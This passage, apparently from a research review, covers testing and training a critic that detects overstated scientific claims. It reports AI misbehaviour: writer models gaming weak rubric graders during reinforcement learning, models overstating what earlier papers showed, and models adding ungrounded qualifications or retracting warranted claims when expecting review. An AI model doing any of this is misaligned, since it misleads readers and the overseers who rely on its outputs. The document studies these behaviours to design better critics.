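The 60 abstracts that Yun and colleagues used are closer to what an overstatement critic should catch. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues assembled them for a 2014 study of how spin affects doctors. They chose 30 trials in which no primary outcome was statistically significant but the abstract overstated the benefit, and wrote a neutral version of each abstract. In one trial, the hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data fit anything from a moderate benefit to a slight harm. The published conclusion was that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its rival, which Boutron's team changed to "not more effective".

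In this set, the edited text is the sound one, so a critic that had learned to flag edited text would do worse than guessing. This makes the set a useful check for artifacts. Some neutral versions also add results that the authors had left out, so the set doesn't test wording alone.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models whether each of 60 abstracts contained spin. The models' average accuracy was 67%, when guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is already an old model, reached 97%. Nobody had trained these models on strengthened claims. A new critic would have almost no room to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these abstracts.

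In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a prompted model also did well on 60 abstracts with known labels, catching all of the spin and wrongly flagging 9% of the clean abstracts. It then flagged 44.6% of more than 600 psychiatric abstracts. If its error rates were the same there, the true share *r* of abstracts with spin satisfies *r* + 0.09(1 − *r*) = 0.446, so *r* is about 39%.

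### Summaries that generalise too far

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes between a text and its summary. A finding about particular patients could become a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result could move into the present tense, and a description could become a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" for blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

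The table gives the share of summaries that added a broad conclusion absent from the original. The originals were 100 medical abstracts, and the prompt was a plain request to summarise.

| Model | Summaries that generalised further |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% |
| DeepSeek | 29% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The summaries are still good test material because nobody asked the models to strengthen claims. Many of the broader claims also contain hedges such as "suggests" or "may", so they should be hard to detect with a hedge-word baseline.

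The labels need more work before a team can use them, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but did not judge whether the broader claim was warranted. Some of the generalisations may therefore be warranted, such as a change from "was associated" to "is associated" that a large and representative study supports.

### Answers about earlier research

In Zyskind's test, models overstated what earlier papers had done. Zyskind took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and kept the paper that answered each question out of the search results. The correct answer was therefore that nobody had studied the question. Each system gave an ordinary answer and, in a fresh session with the same papers, a yes or no.

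GPT-6-Astra classified 98% of the questions as unstudied when limited to yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. For the other five systems, the gap was between 30 and 62 percentage points. A typical answer, from GPT-6-Sol, began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The hedge makes the answer look careful, but it still overstates what earlier papers studied.

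Zyskind also checked individual statements implying that a cited paper had answered the question, or all but one core part of it. Of 43 such statements, 34 were wrong because the paper differed from the question in several parts. The models rejected 31 of those 34 when they later checked the papers one at a time, usually with the full text.

On a larger set of questions that Zyskind made by altering published ones, the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong statements (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%). The wrong statements came from heavily altered questions and the correct ones from lightly altered questions, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. In another test, where every system received the same papers, the models rejected 21 of 26 wrong statements but kept only 9 of 12 correct ones.

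These results favour making the critic a separate step that checks one claim against one source, which seems to work better than asking the writing model to be careful. When Zyskind told models to state their judgement first, the share of plain answers rose from 52% to 63%. Building the answer from the separate judgement and the paper checks raised it to 92%. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The models that Yun and colleagues tested could often detect spin when asked, but their plain-language summaries still repeated it.

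The separate step should also include the full paper. On the 40 questions, checking full texts instead of abstracts raised GPT-6-Astra's share of plain answers from 62% to 92%.

Language models supplied all the labels in this study. The coders weren't told which system had written an answer or whether the question was really open, but GPT-6-Astra both graded the cited papers and was one of the systems tested. With its answers excluded, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong statements. This rules out GPT-6-Astra simply agreeing with itself as the explanation, though the models could all be wrong in the same way about what counts as a close match.

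### A procedure for testing a critic

1. **Sample by source and date, and never by wording.** Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight journals. Bratton and colleagues drew at random where a university had issued more than ten relevant releases in a period. A team that searched for sentences without hedges would miss every claim like "daily walking may cure insomnia", and its hedge-word baseline would have nothing to count.
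2. **Use claims newer than the models.** CopeNLU's *scientific-exaggeration-detection* puts Wright and Augenstein's training and test files online, where a language model may have learned the answers. Zyskind found signs that six current systems recognised 55% of the research ideas in an older public test, and more of the ideas that reviewers had rated highly.
3. **Label without seeing the critic's output.** The labelling procedure for edited claims works here too, though two people should judge every claim, without knowing who or what wrote it. It helps to settle the facts first. For 250 randomly chosen cancer trials, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, recorded whether each trial had met its primary end point, which limits what its conclusion can claim.
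4. **Record the type of overstatement.** Natural claims need labels for advice and omission as well as certainty, causality and scope. If a critic catches 54 of 60 causal overstatements but only eight of 40 scope ones, its overall recall of 62% describes neither.
5. **Run the baselines on the same claims.** One is the hedge-word baseline. Another is the critic's own base model, prompted but not trained, with the same evidence. If the trained critic does no better than this model, the strengthened claims have taught it nothing useful for natural text. A strong current model is a third comparison, since it may make the training unnecessary.
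6. **Set the cut-off on separate natural claims.** In Ajdovec and colleagues' test, the best cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.1 for some language models and 0.3 for others. A cut-off chosen on edited claims may be just as unsuitable for natural ones.

If 5% of claims are overstated, two people have to label a random sample of about 1,000 to find 50 overstated ones. A team can find more by adding claims from abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Manual audits cited by Ajdovec and colleagues found spin in 47% to 71% of such abstracts. This method selects claims by the trial's result rather than their wording, but the team should report the added claims separately because they make overstatement look more common than it is.

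### The transfer ratio

To compare edited and natural claims, a team needs a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how many claims are overstated. The usual choice is the area under the curve (AUC), or ranking accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen overstated claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*s*ₒ > *s*ₛ) + ½ P(*s*ₒ = *s*ₛ)

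Here *s*ₒ is the score of the overstated claim and *s*ₛ the score of the sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The transfer ratio is the share of the critic's gain over guessing that remains on natural claims:

transfer ratio = (AUC on natural claims − 0.5) / (AUC on edited claims − 0.5)

Suppose a critic's AUC is 0.95 on edited claims and 0.68 on natural ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the critic keeps 0.18 / 0.45, or 40%, of its gain over chance. Dividing the raw AUCs would give 72% and make the loss look much smaller, because even a critic that guessed on natural claims would appear to keep 53%.

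A low ratio can have causes other than reliance on edit artifacts. Labels on natural claims contain more errors, which lower any critic's AUC. If 10% of the claims labelled overstated are really sound, 10% of those labelled sound are really overstated, and the errors are unrelated to the critic's scores, the AUC's gain over guessing shrinks by a fifth. A critic that judged natural claims as well as edited ones would then fall from 0.95 to 0.86, a ratio of 80%. Natural overstatements may also be subtler than edited ones. The prompted base model helps separate these explanations because it wasn't trained on the edits. If its AUC falls by as much as the critic's, the natural claims are probably just harder.

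The sample also has to be large enough. With 50 overstated claims among 1,000, an AUC of 0.68 has a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.76. The transfer ratio could then be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, even if the AUC on edited claims were known exactly.

Both AUCs should come from asking the critic the same question, because the wording can change the result. Zyskind gave models pairs of studied and unstudied questions with the same related papers. The models' estimates of the probability that a question had already been studied separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, but their novelty grades had an AUC of only 0.52.

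### How rare overstatement lowers precision

A critic can rank natural claims well and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of overstated claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are really overstated, depends on how common overstatement is:

precision = 0.8*r* / (0.8*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the share of claims that are overstated. The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

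| Share overstated | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 22%, as in Wright and Augenstein's pairs | 176 | 78 | 69% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The critic is equally good in every row. On a balanced test set, nearly nine in ten of its flags are correct, but if 5% of claims are overstated, only three in ten are. A 5% rate is plausible for serious overstatement, since Singha Roy and colleagues rated only about 6% of one model's conclusions as severely overstated.

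To keep its 89% precision at that rate, the critic would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound claims instead of 10%. A test set with 100 sound claims is too small to measure a false-alarm rate that low, because a critic that met the target would usually flag one of them or none.

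## What experiments with inserted errors show about transfer

No known study trains a critic only on strengthened claims and tests it on natural overstatement, so the evidence on transfer has to come from related experiments. The closest is by Cai and colleagues, who included some edited training sentences that widen a finding's scope or add a cause. But all their trained models also learned from labelled errors of the same kind as those in the test. Their results therefore show what edited sentences add to training on such errors, but not whether they could replace them.

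### The closest case

Cai and colleagues took their data from a 2026 competition at NLPCC, a conference on natural language processing. One part has 17,547 sentences from AI-generated paragraphs about experimental results. Of these, 605 go beyond the evidence in scope, and 276 give a cause or mechanism that the evidence doesn't support. The competition's guidelines don't specify whether a model made these errors while writing or someone inserted them. If someone inserted them, a good score would only show transfer from one set of edits to another.

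The table gives the F1 scores of one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters after training on different data.

| Training data | Edited scope errors added | F1, scope too broad | F1, unsupported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition data only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| With edits that copy specific error patterns | 510 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| With edits of more general types | 100 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| With five times as many of the general edits | 500 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
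| With edits to papers from other sciences | 180 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Before training, the model's score on scope errors was zero. Training on the competition's 543 labelled scope errors raised it to 0.80, and adding the edits then changed it by at most 0.03, which could be chance in so small a test. The edits may have added so little because the model had already learned most of what it could learn from the edits by training on the labelled errors. A team with no labelled errors could gain much more from edits, or could end up with a critic that recognises only the team's own edits.

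The choice of test set mattered far more than the edits. Cai and colleagues' complete system, which combines seven models, averaged an F1 of 0.57 on the competition's public test and 0.91 on its hidden one. The runner-up scored almost the same (0.58 and 0.91), so the difference must come from the tests. Neither Cai and colleagues nor the guidelines explain it.

The competition's other part has a label for overstatement. Each claim comes with a paper it cites, and a system decides whether the paper supports the claim, supports only a weaker one, only shares its topic or is irrelevant. In *HNR-DAC*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 1,945 of these claims, 337 of them overstated, and added no edits. On a development set with 38 overstated claims, its F1 for overstatement was 0.96. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4, which had instructions but no training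 on the task, scored 0.59 and 0.53. A few hundred overstated examples can evidently be enough to train a model to detect overstatement when the training and test claims come from the same source.

Some of that success may come from the wording of the claims. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of their classifier with two search systems, one better than the other at finding the relevant paragraphs. The better search raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.85 for claims that only shared the paper's topic, and from 0.54 to 0.73 for irrelevant ones. For the 38 overstated claims, F1 was 0.95 with both. The weaker search may have found the right paragraphs for these claims too, or the classifier may have relied less on the paragraphs when judging them. A baseline given only the claims would help to separate these explanations.

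The same experiments show that a critic can fail because its evidence changes between training and use. The simpler classifier had trained on paragraphs that annotators chose, and they chose none for irrelevant claims, so it could learn to recognise those claims by the missing text. In use, the search returns a paragraph for every claim. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on the search system's results instead, average F1 over the four labels rose from 0.80 to 0.96. An overstatement critic should also train on evidence from the search system it will use.

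### Injected errors in arithmetic and Sudoku

The clearest failure of transfer comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, in which David Wu, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to notice their own mistakes. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

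Each model was trained in two versions. One was trained only on correct worked solutions, and the other on solutions with one to four errors inserted into 20% of them. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The second version learned to produce the admission and the correction, but the training never rewarded it for producing the error.

To test a model, Wu and colleagues gave it a solution that stopped just after the first error and let it continue. The error was either injected or a real one made by the version trained only on correct solutions.

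| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition held up best for Qwen in multiplication, but even there the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When a model recognized a mistake but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. Training with injected errors improved final accuracy by less than 5% in multiplication. In Sudoku, it improved accuracy by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama but did not improve it for Gemma.

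Poor coverage of real errors is an unlikely reason for Gemma's drop from 83% to 20%. Wu and colleagues designed the injected errors by studying the mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To measure coverage, they took 100 real errors from each model and sampled 10,000 injected errors at the step where the model had gone wrong. At least one sample matched the real error exactly in 95% of cases for Qwen, 96% for Llama and 99% for Gemma. They measured this only in multiplication, so poor coverage could still have caused the drop from 94% to 8% in Sudoku.

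Wu and colleagues conclude that real errors depend on context in a way that injected ones do not. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right and detects an error whenever its own answer to the step is different. It will detect about 98% of the errors injected at random steps. But real errors are concentrated in steps that are hard for similar models. If the model would make the same mistake at 80% of those steps, it will detect only 20% of the real errors, even if every one of those wrong answers also appeared in its training.

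The difficulty of checking doesn't seem to cause the collapse in recognition. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, and recognition still collapsed. They also asked language models to insert more realistic errors, but in early experiments the models often flagged the mistake in the text or made implausible-looking errors.

The comparison with an overstatement critic is limited because the models were very small, the tasks were toy problems, and each model was continuing a solution as if it had made the error itself. A separate critic doesn't have to share the writer's weak spots, but it probably shares some if the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the claim.

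### Inserted and real software bugs

Researchers who build bug detectors had run into a similar problem years earlier. Real bugs are scarce, so they trained the detectors on correct programs into which they had inserted bugs. The detectors did very well on new inserted bugs but very badly on real code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separated two causes of this gap.

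They started with a detector for wrong-variable bugs that was nearly perfect on inserted bugs. When they replaced these with real bugs from GitHub, its precision fell by 7% and its recall by 56%, so the added errors were mostly missed bugs. They then added a large amount of correct code, because bugs are rare in practice. This mostly caused false alarms, and precision dropped to 3%.

To fix this, they trained in two phases, first on a balanced set with about 150,000 inserted bugs, and then on a few hundred real bugs among many thousands of correct functions. The table compares this with other ways to use the same kinds of data. All the tests use real bugs. The second bug type is a wrong operator, such as "<" where the program needs "<=".

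| Training | Wrong variable, precision | Wrong variable, recall | Wrong operator, precision | Wrong operator, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs at a realistic rate | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

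The test for wrong variables had 336 bugs and 61,539 correct functions. The detector trained only on inserted bugs found about 119 of the bugs but raised about 3,350 false alarms. The two-phase detector found only about 46, with about 25 false alarms. Part of this change came from flagging fewer functions overall, but the two-phase detector also separated bugs from correct functions better. Its average precision, which summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, was three to four times as high as that of detectors trained on inserted bugs alone or on the mixture.

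Realistic rates alone were not enough, as the fourth row shows, and neither were real bugs alone. With only 626 real wrong-variable bugs to train on, the detector learned to label everything correct. Mixing real and inserted bugs failed because the inserted ones outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to one, so the real bugs had little influence on training.

A more sophisticated way to insert bugs didn't help much. He et al. tried BugLab, an earlier system that learns which bugs to insert while a detector learns to find them. With a different type of detector, precision on wrong-variable bugs was about 1% whether the detector was trained on BugLab's bugs or on random ones. BugLab trains without real bugs, so it can learn to insert bugs that are hard to detect but not realistic.

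The two-phase detector also found bugs outside the prepared test. He and colleagues ran it on more than 1,000 current software projects and checked 100 of its 427 warnings about wrong variables. Fifty were bugs, 10 were minor problems with the code and 40 were false alarms.

### Grammatical errors copied from learners

Work on grammar shows that training on a single mixture of inserted and real errors can work. In *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns*, Rei, Felice and colleagues (2017) wanted more data to train a detector of mistakes in learners' English. They warn that naive methods produce unnatural errors and can teach a detector misleading patterns, so they used real essays with corrections to learn how to generate errors.

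One method extracts patterns from the corrections and applies them in reverse. If a teacher changed "we went shop" to "we went shopping", the program can turn a correct "shopping" into "shop" in a similar sentence. The other method treats error insertion as translation from correct English into learners' English.

| Training data | F0.5 on learners' essays |
|---|---|
| Real errors only | 44.8 |
| With inserted errors of five common types | 46.5 |
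| With errors from patterns | 47.8 |
| With errors from translation | 48.4 |
| With errors from patterns and translation | 49.1 |

F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. The best mixture raised precision from 54% to 61% and recall from 27% to 28%. It also helped on a second set of essays, which two annotators marked separately. The five common types covered only about 36% of the errors in that set's training data, which may be why methods that could copy any type of error did better.

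The mixture of artificial and real data was also less unbalanced than the one that failed for software bugs. Measured by text size, each method added about five times as much artificial data as real data. Rei and colleagues found that staying close to the learners' style and vocabulary helped more than just adding text.

Grammatical errors are easier to detect than overstatements in one important way, because most of them are visible in the sentence itself. A detector can find those without reading anything else. An overstatement critic that read only the sentence would be relying on the shortcut that the tests in earlier sections are meant to expose.

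### Fact-checkers for summaries

Checking a summary against its source is closer to the critic's task, since both require comparing two texts. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) made false versions of sentences from news articles using rules, such as swapping names or numbers, and trained a model, FactCC, to detect them. On summaries written by other systems, FactCC did better than models trained on standard inference and fact-checking data.

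In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that simple inserted errors didn't resemble the errors models made on XSum, a dataset in which one sentence summarizes a whole news article. Such a sentence has to reword and combine facts, so its errors are rarely a single swapped name. Errors that people marked in detail were better training data than the synthetic ones.

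Later synthetic data worked much better. For *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett used GPT-4 to build claims and documents in which some facts followed only from combining several sentences. They then removed one of those sentences, so that the document no longer fully supported the unchanged claim. Their best model, which also trained on examples from an existing inference dataset, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of human-labelled tests with only 770 million parameters. This result supports changing the evidence as well as the claim, although a missing fact is a simpler fault than a causal verb that a study's design can't justify.

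### What separates success from failure

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so none of them isolates a single cause.

| Experiment | Source of the inserted errors | Real or labelled errors in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Rules based on models' mistakes, at random steps | None | Recognition of real errors fell, usually steeply |
| He and colleagues, inserted bugs only | Random rules | None | 3% and 10% precision |
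| He and colleagues, two phases | Random rules | Hundreds, in a second phase | 65% and 52% precision |
| Rei and colleagues | Patterns and translation learned from real errors | Yes, in the same phase | F0.5 rose by about four points |
| Cai and colleagues | A language model following patterns from labelled errors | Yes, in the same phase | Little change on scope errors |
| *MiniCheck* | GPT-4, partly by changing the evidence | Examples from another dataset | Matched GPT-4 |

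The predictions for strengthened claims that follow are inferences, since nobody has tested them.

Training on errors copied from real ones worked better than training on errors made from a short list of rules, and BugLab's poor results suggest that making errors harder to find does not make up for a lack of realism. CriticGPT fits this pattern, since experienced programmers wrote the bugs it was trained on and its skill carried over to natural bugs. Training on edits modelled on real press releases, or on what language models do when asked to make a paragraph compelling, should therefore transfer better than training on swaps such as "may be" to "is".

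People and models probably overstate most where the stronger claim sounds plausible. An editor who strengthens hedged claims at random will often produce statements that nobody would be tempted to make. "Daily walking reduces poor sleep" is tempting because most readers already believe it, whereas "daily walking reduces hearing loss" would make them look for the evidence. A critic trained on random edits may catch the implausible claims and miss the plausible ones. A team could reduce this risk by strengthening claims in the places where writers tend to overstate, and by using different model families for the writer and the critic.

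The evidence on model size is weak. Wu and colleagues' models were tiny, but so was the one that succeeded in *MiniCheck*. Wang and colleagues' classifier improved by about two points of average F1 when its size increased from 9 to 27 billion parameters. Size can also help a model learn the wrong thing, since OpenAI's larger discriminators were better at detecting that code had been tampered with. A larger critic will probably do better on natural overstatement, but perhaps only because its base model was already good at the task.

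**Including real cases in the training** is the condition with the best support, because He and colleagues varied it while keeping the test the same. A critic trained only on strengthened claims will probably raise too many false alarms on ordinary papers. A second training phase with a few hundred natural overstatements, among many more sound claims, should help more than adding the same examples to a large set of edited claims. If the team does mix them, the edited claims shouldn't outnumber the natural cases by hundreds to one.

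Finding those natural cases is harder for claims than for code. He et al. could search project histories for bug fixes. The nearest equivalent for claims is a sentence that an author toned down after peer review, but someone would still have to check each one against the evidence, because authors also soften sound claims.

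## Using the critic in review and in training

A team can use a critic to flag claims for a human reader or to score another model's writing while that model trains. Training needs a much more reliable critic, because a reader can dismiss a wrong flag, but the model learns to produce whatever the critic scores well, including text that exploits the critic's mistakes.

### Setting a threshold for flags

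The threshold depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the probability that a claim is overstated, the critic should flag it when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

The critic should flag every claim with *p* above 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, or above 50% if the two are equally bad.

A critic score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of claims with that score are overstated. To convert scores into probabilities, people can label a few hundred natural claims and calculate the share that are overstated in each score range. The counts in the table are invented.

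| Critic's score | Claims labelled | Overstated | Share overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Above 0.8 | 40 | 24 | 60% |

With a limit of 20%, the critic flags every claim that scores above 0.6. It raises 100 flags and catches 39 of the 53 overstatements. With a limit of 50%, it raises only 40 flags but catches 24 overstatements, fewer than half. As with precision, a balanced sample would make the shares in the last column too high. The shares are also rough. With 15 overstatements among 60 claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%.

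### What a flag should show

A flag should show the phrase that overstates, a quotation of the passage that limits it, and a wording that the passage supports, as the reference note for a tampered claim does. No known study compares ways of presenting such flags, so this format is a design proposal.

The quotation lets the reader check the verdict. Liao and colleagues gave a prompted language model a summary of each paper's methods and results and asked whether these supported the paper's claims. Two PhD students then used the same material to check 12 claims that the model had called overstated or contradicted. There was no claim on which both students agreed with the model. This was a small test of one model, but readers who saw only the verdicts would have missed the problem.

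The critic should suggest the strongest wording that the evidence supports. Replacing "reduces" with "may possibly be associated with" would remove the overstatement in the nurses' claim but understate what the survey found, and a busy author may accept any suggestion that clears the flag.

### When to withhold a verdict

Like a human labeller, the critic should withhold its verdict when the evidence is missing or unreadable. It should also withhold its verdict when its answer changes for no good reason. *Jagged Judges* (2026) proposes three ways to test how stable a model judge's verdict is: asking again with the same or an equivalent prompt, challenging the verdict once, and challenging it repeatedly over several turns.

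The most useful test of an overstatement critic is probably to repeat the question with equivalent prompts. If the critic flags a claim under three of them and passes it under two, it should answer "cannot tell". Responses to a challenge are harder to interpret, because a good critic should change its verdict when the challenge points to a passage it missed. A stable verdict can also be wrong, since a critic that only looks for the word "may" would give the same answer every time.

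The reader should see a withheld verdict marked as "not judged", because an unmarked claim looks like one that has passed.

### What a writer model could learn

Suppose a writer model loses a point for each flag but none for a claim that is too weak, and the critic wrongly flags the warranted claim "daily walking is associated with fewer reports of poor sleep" 10% of the time but flags the version with "may be associated" only 2% of the time. The writer loses fewer points on average with the hedged version, so training will favour it even though the survey supports the plainer one. The writer loses no points if it leaves the claim out. This can happen even if the critic does more than count hedges, because training can amplify a slight preference for them.

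The writer could also reword the overstatement without weakening it. If the critic has mostly learned to react to verbs such as "reduces" and "proves", it may not flag "a daily walk is the secret of a well-rested nurse", and word lists have similar gaps.

No known study trains a writer against an overstatement critic, so both predictions are inferences. Researchers have observed parts of the pattern in other kinds of training.

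The closest case is *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to caption images, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. When the judge gave each caption a single score, the model soon invented fewer details, but its captions became much shorter and left out more of what the images showed. This happened even though the judge's instructions were to consider coverage and penalise strategic hedging.

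In another version, the judge listed individual errors, and the reward also fell if a caption contained more than a few phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B". The model trained with this penalty used 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words, and the one trained without it used 1.75. With only these two trained models to compare, we can't tell whether training without the penalty increased hedging or the penalty reduced hedging that was already there.

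*CoRe* (2026) describes a looser parallel. A model that rewrites video-search queries learned to raise its score by adding clauses, because the scoring model slightly favoured queries that matched more words. The added clauses covered several possible meanings instead of expressing doubt.

There is stronger evidence that writers exploit a weak grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer medical and science questions while another model graded its answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then checked the grades. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. In about a sixth of all wrongly credited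 cases, the answer made the main claim but lacked a required element, such as a reason or a qualifier.

Some problems remained even with a stronger grader. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without the criteria preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, which the criteria did not fully capture. Training with an accurate overstatement critic could have a similar effect if nothing else in the training rewards informative claims.

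Penalising one fault can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised a small Llama model for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged. A penalty on confident wording might likewise lead a writer to produce long or evasive text, though nobody has tested this.

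The reward should therefore penalize understated and missing claims as well as overstated ones. A withheld verdict should get a neutral score. *ClaimDiff-RL* assigns one when the judge finds nothing to compare, so that a vague caption can't get full marks.

### Defensive writing in current models

Some models already add unnecessary qualifications when they expect criticism. Liao and colleagues define defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the material the model received. They tested eight GPT versions and four models from other developers on 77 paragraphs from 20 papers. Each model saw one paragraph at a time, with a note on where it appeared in the paper.

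A language model then compared every sentence of the rewrites with the original paragraph. It counted three kinds of sentence as *ungrounded qualifications*: statements about what the results do not show, doubts absent from the original, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". In a test with planted sentences, it caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

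The table shows some of the results when the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. A claim is *softened* if the rewrite weakens it or limits it to the tested settings, and *retracted* if the rewrite denies it as the authors stated it.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, result paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | – | – |
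| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

A single paragraph does not support these qualifications, but the rest of the paper might. The two PhD students who read the full papers agreed that GPT-6-astra had retracted 18 claims, and both considered 13 of the retractions warranted and one unnecessary. None of the 18 claims was judged supported by both students. The students also assessed 60 added qualifications, of which GPT-6-astra had added 36. Both judged 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

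The students checked rewrites from a different prompt, an instruction for the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns, so their check doesn't show how many of the retractions behind the 7.9% were warranted. The 7.9% may also be too high, because the automatic tracker had counted 46 retractions among the rewrites they checked.

The request greatly affected how many ungrounded qualifications the models added. When asked only to polish a paragraph, every model added few, about as many as the originals contained. Asking GPT-6-astra for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, produced about 80% as many ungrounded qualifications as asking it to make the paragraph withstand review. Asking it to state each claim "as strongly as the evidence warrants" produced about half as many and also halved the retractions.

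In the experiment closest to writing with a critic, each model reviewed a paragraph and revised it to answer its own review. After one round, three GPT versions retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

Liao and colleagues observed only the behavior of finished models, none of them trained against an overstatement critic, and could not tell which part of training causes defensive writing. Their results show that some current models already write defensively and that a reward for caution could reinforce this habit.

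### Whether model judges favour hedged text

The judge could provide the reward for such caution. Liao and colleagues had two models review the rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. The rewrites GPT-6-astra wrote for a critical reviewer scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions. When another model removed only the qualifications from four writers' rewrites, the overall score fell by 0.82 points on average and the soundness score by 1.12. Lost content may explain part of the drop, since the rewrites that lost the fewest words fell by only 0.41 points.

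Four PhD students who read GPT-6-astra's rewrites had the opposite reaction, rating the polished versions 5.75 for ease of reading on a seven-point scale and the versions written for a critical reviewer 5.05. They also thought the authors sounded less certain in the versions for a critical reviewer. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both, so the qualifications made the text harder to read but didn't prevent basic understanding.

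Other studies have found that model judges penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported this for older models, while weakening phrases barely changed human judges' accuracy (87.3% without them, 87.0% with them). In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scoring job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

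Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

The kind of hedge may explain some of the disagreement. "I'm not entirely sure" suggests the speaker may be wrong, whereas "these comparisons do not isolate the effect of length" sounds like a careful scientific point. The instructions may matter too, because Liao and colleagues asked their reviewers whether the claims matched the evidence. But the AI reviewers in *Style over Substance?* gave papers lower scores after hedges were added, so judges don't always favour caution in scientific text.

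A team therefore has to test its own critic. The balanced test set already shows whether the critic misses overstatements in hedged claims. The team can also add a redundant qualification to claims that fit their evidence and check whether the overstatement score falls.

### Monitoring the critic in use

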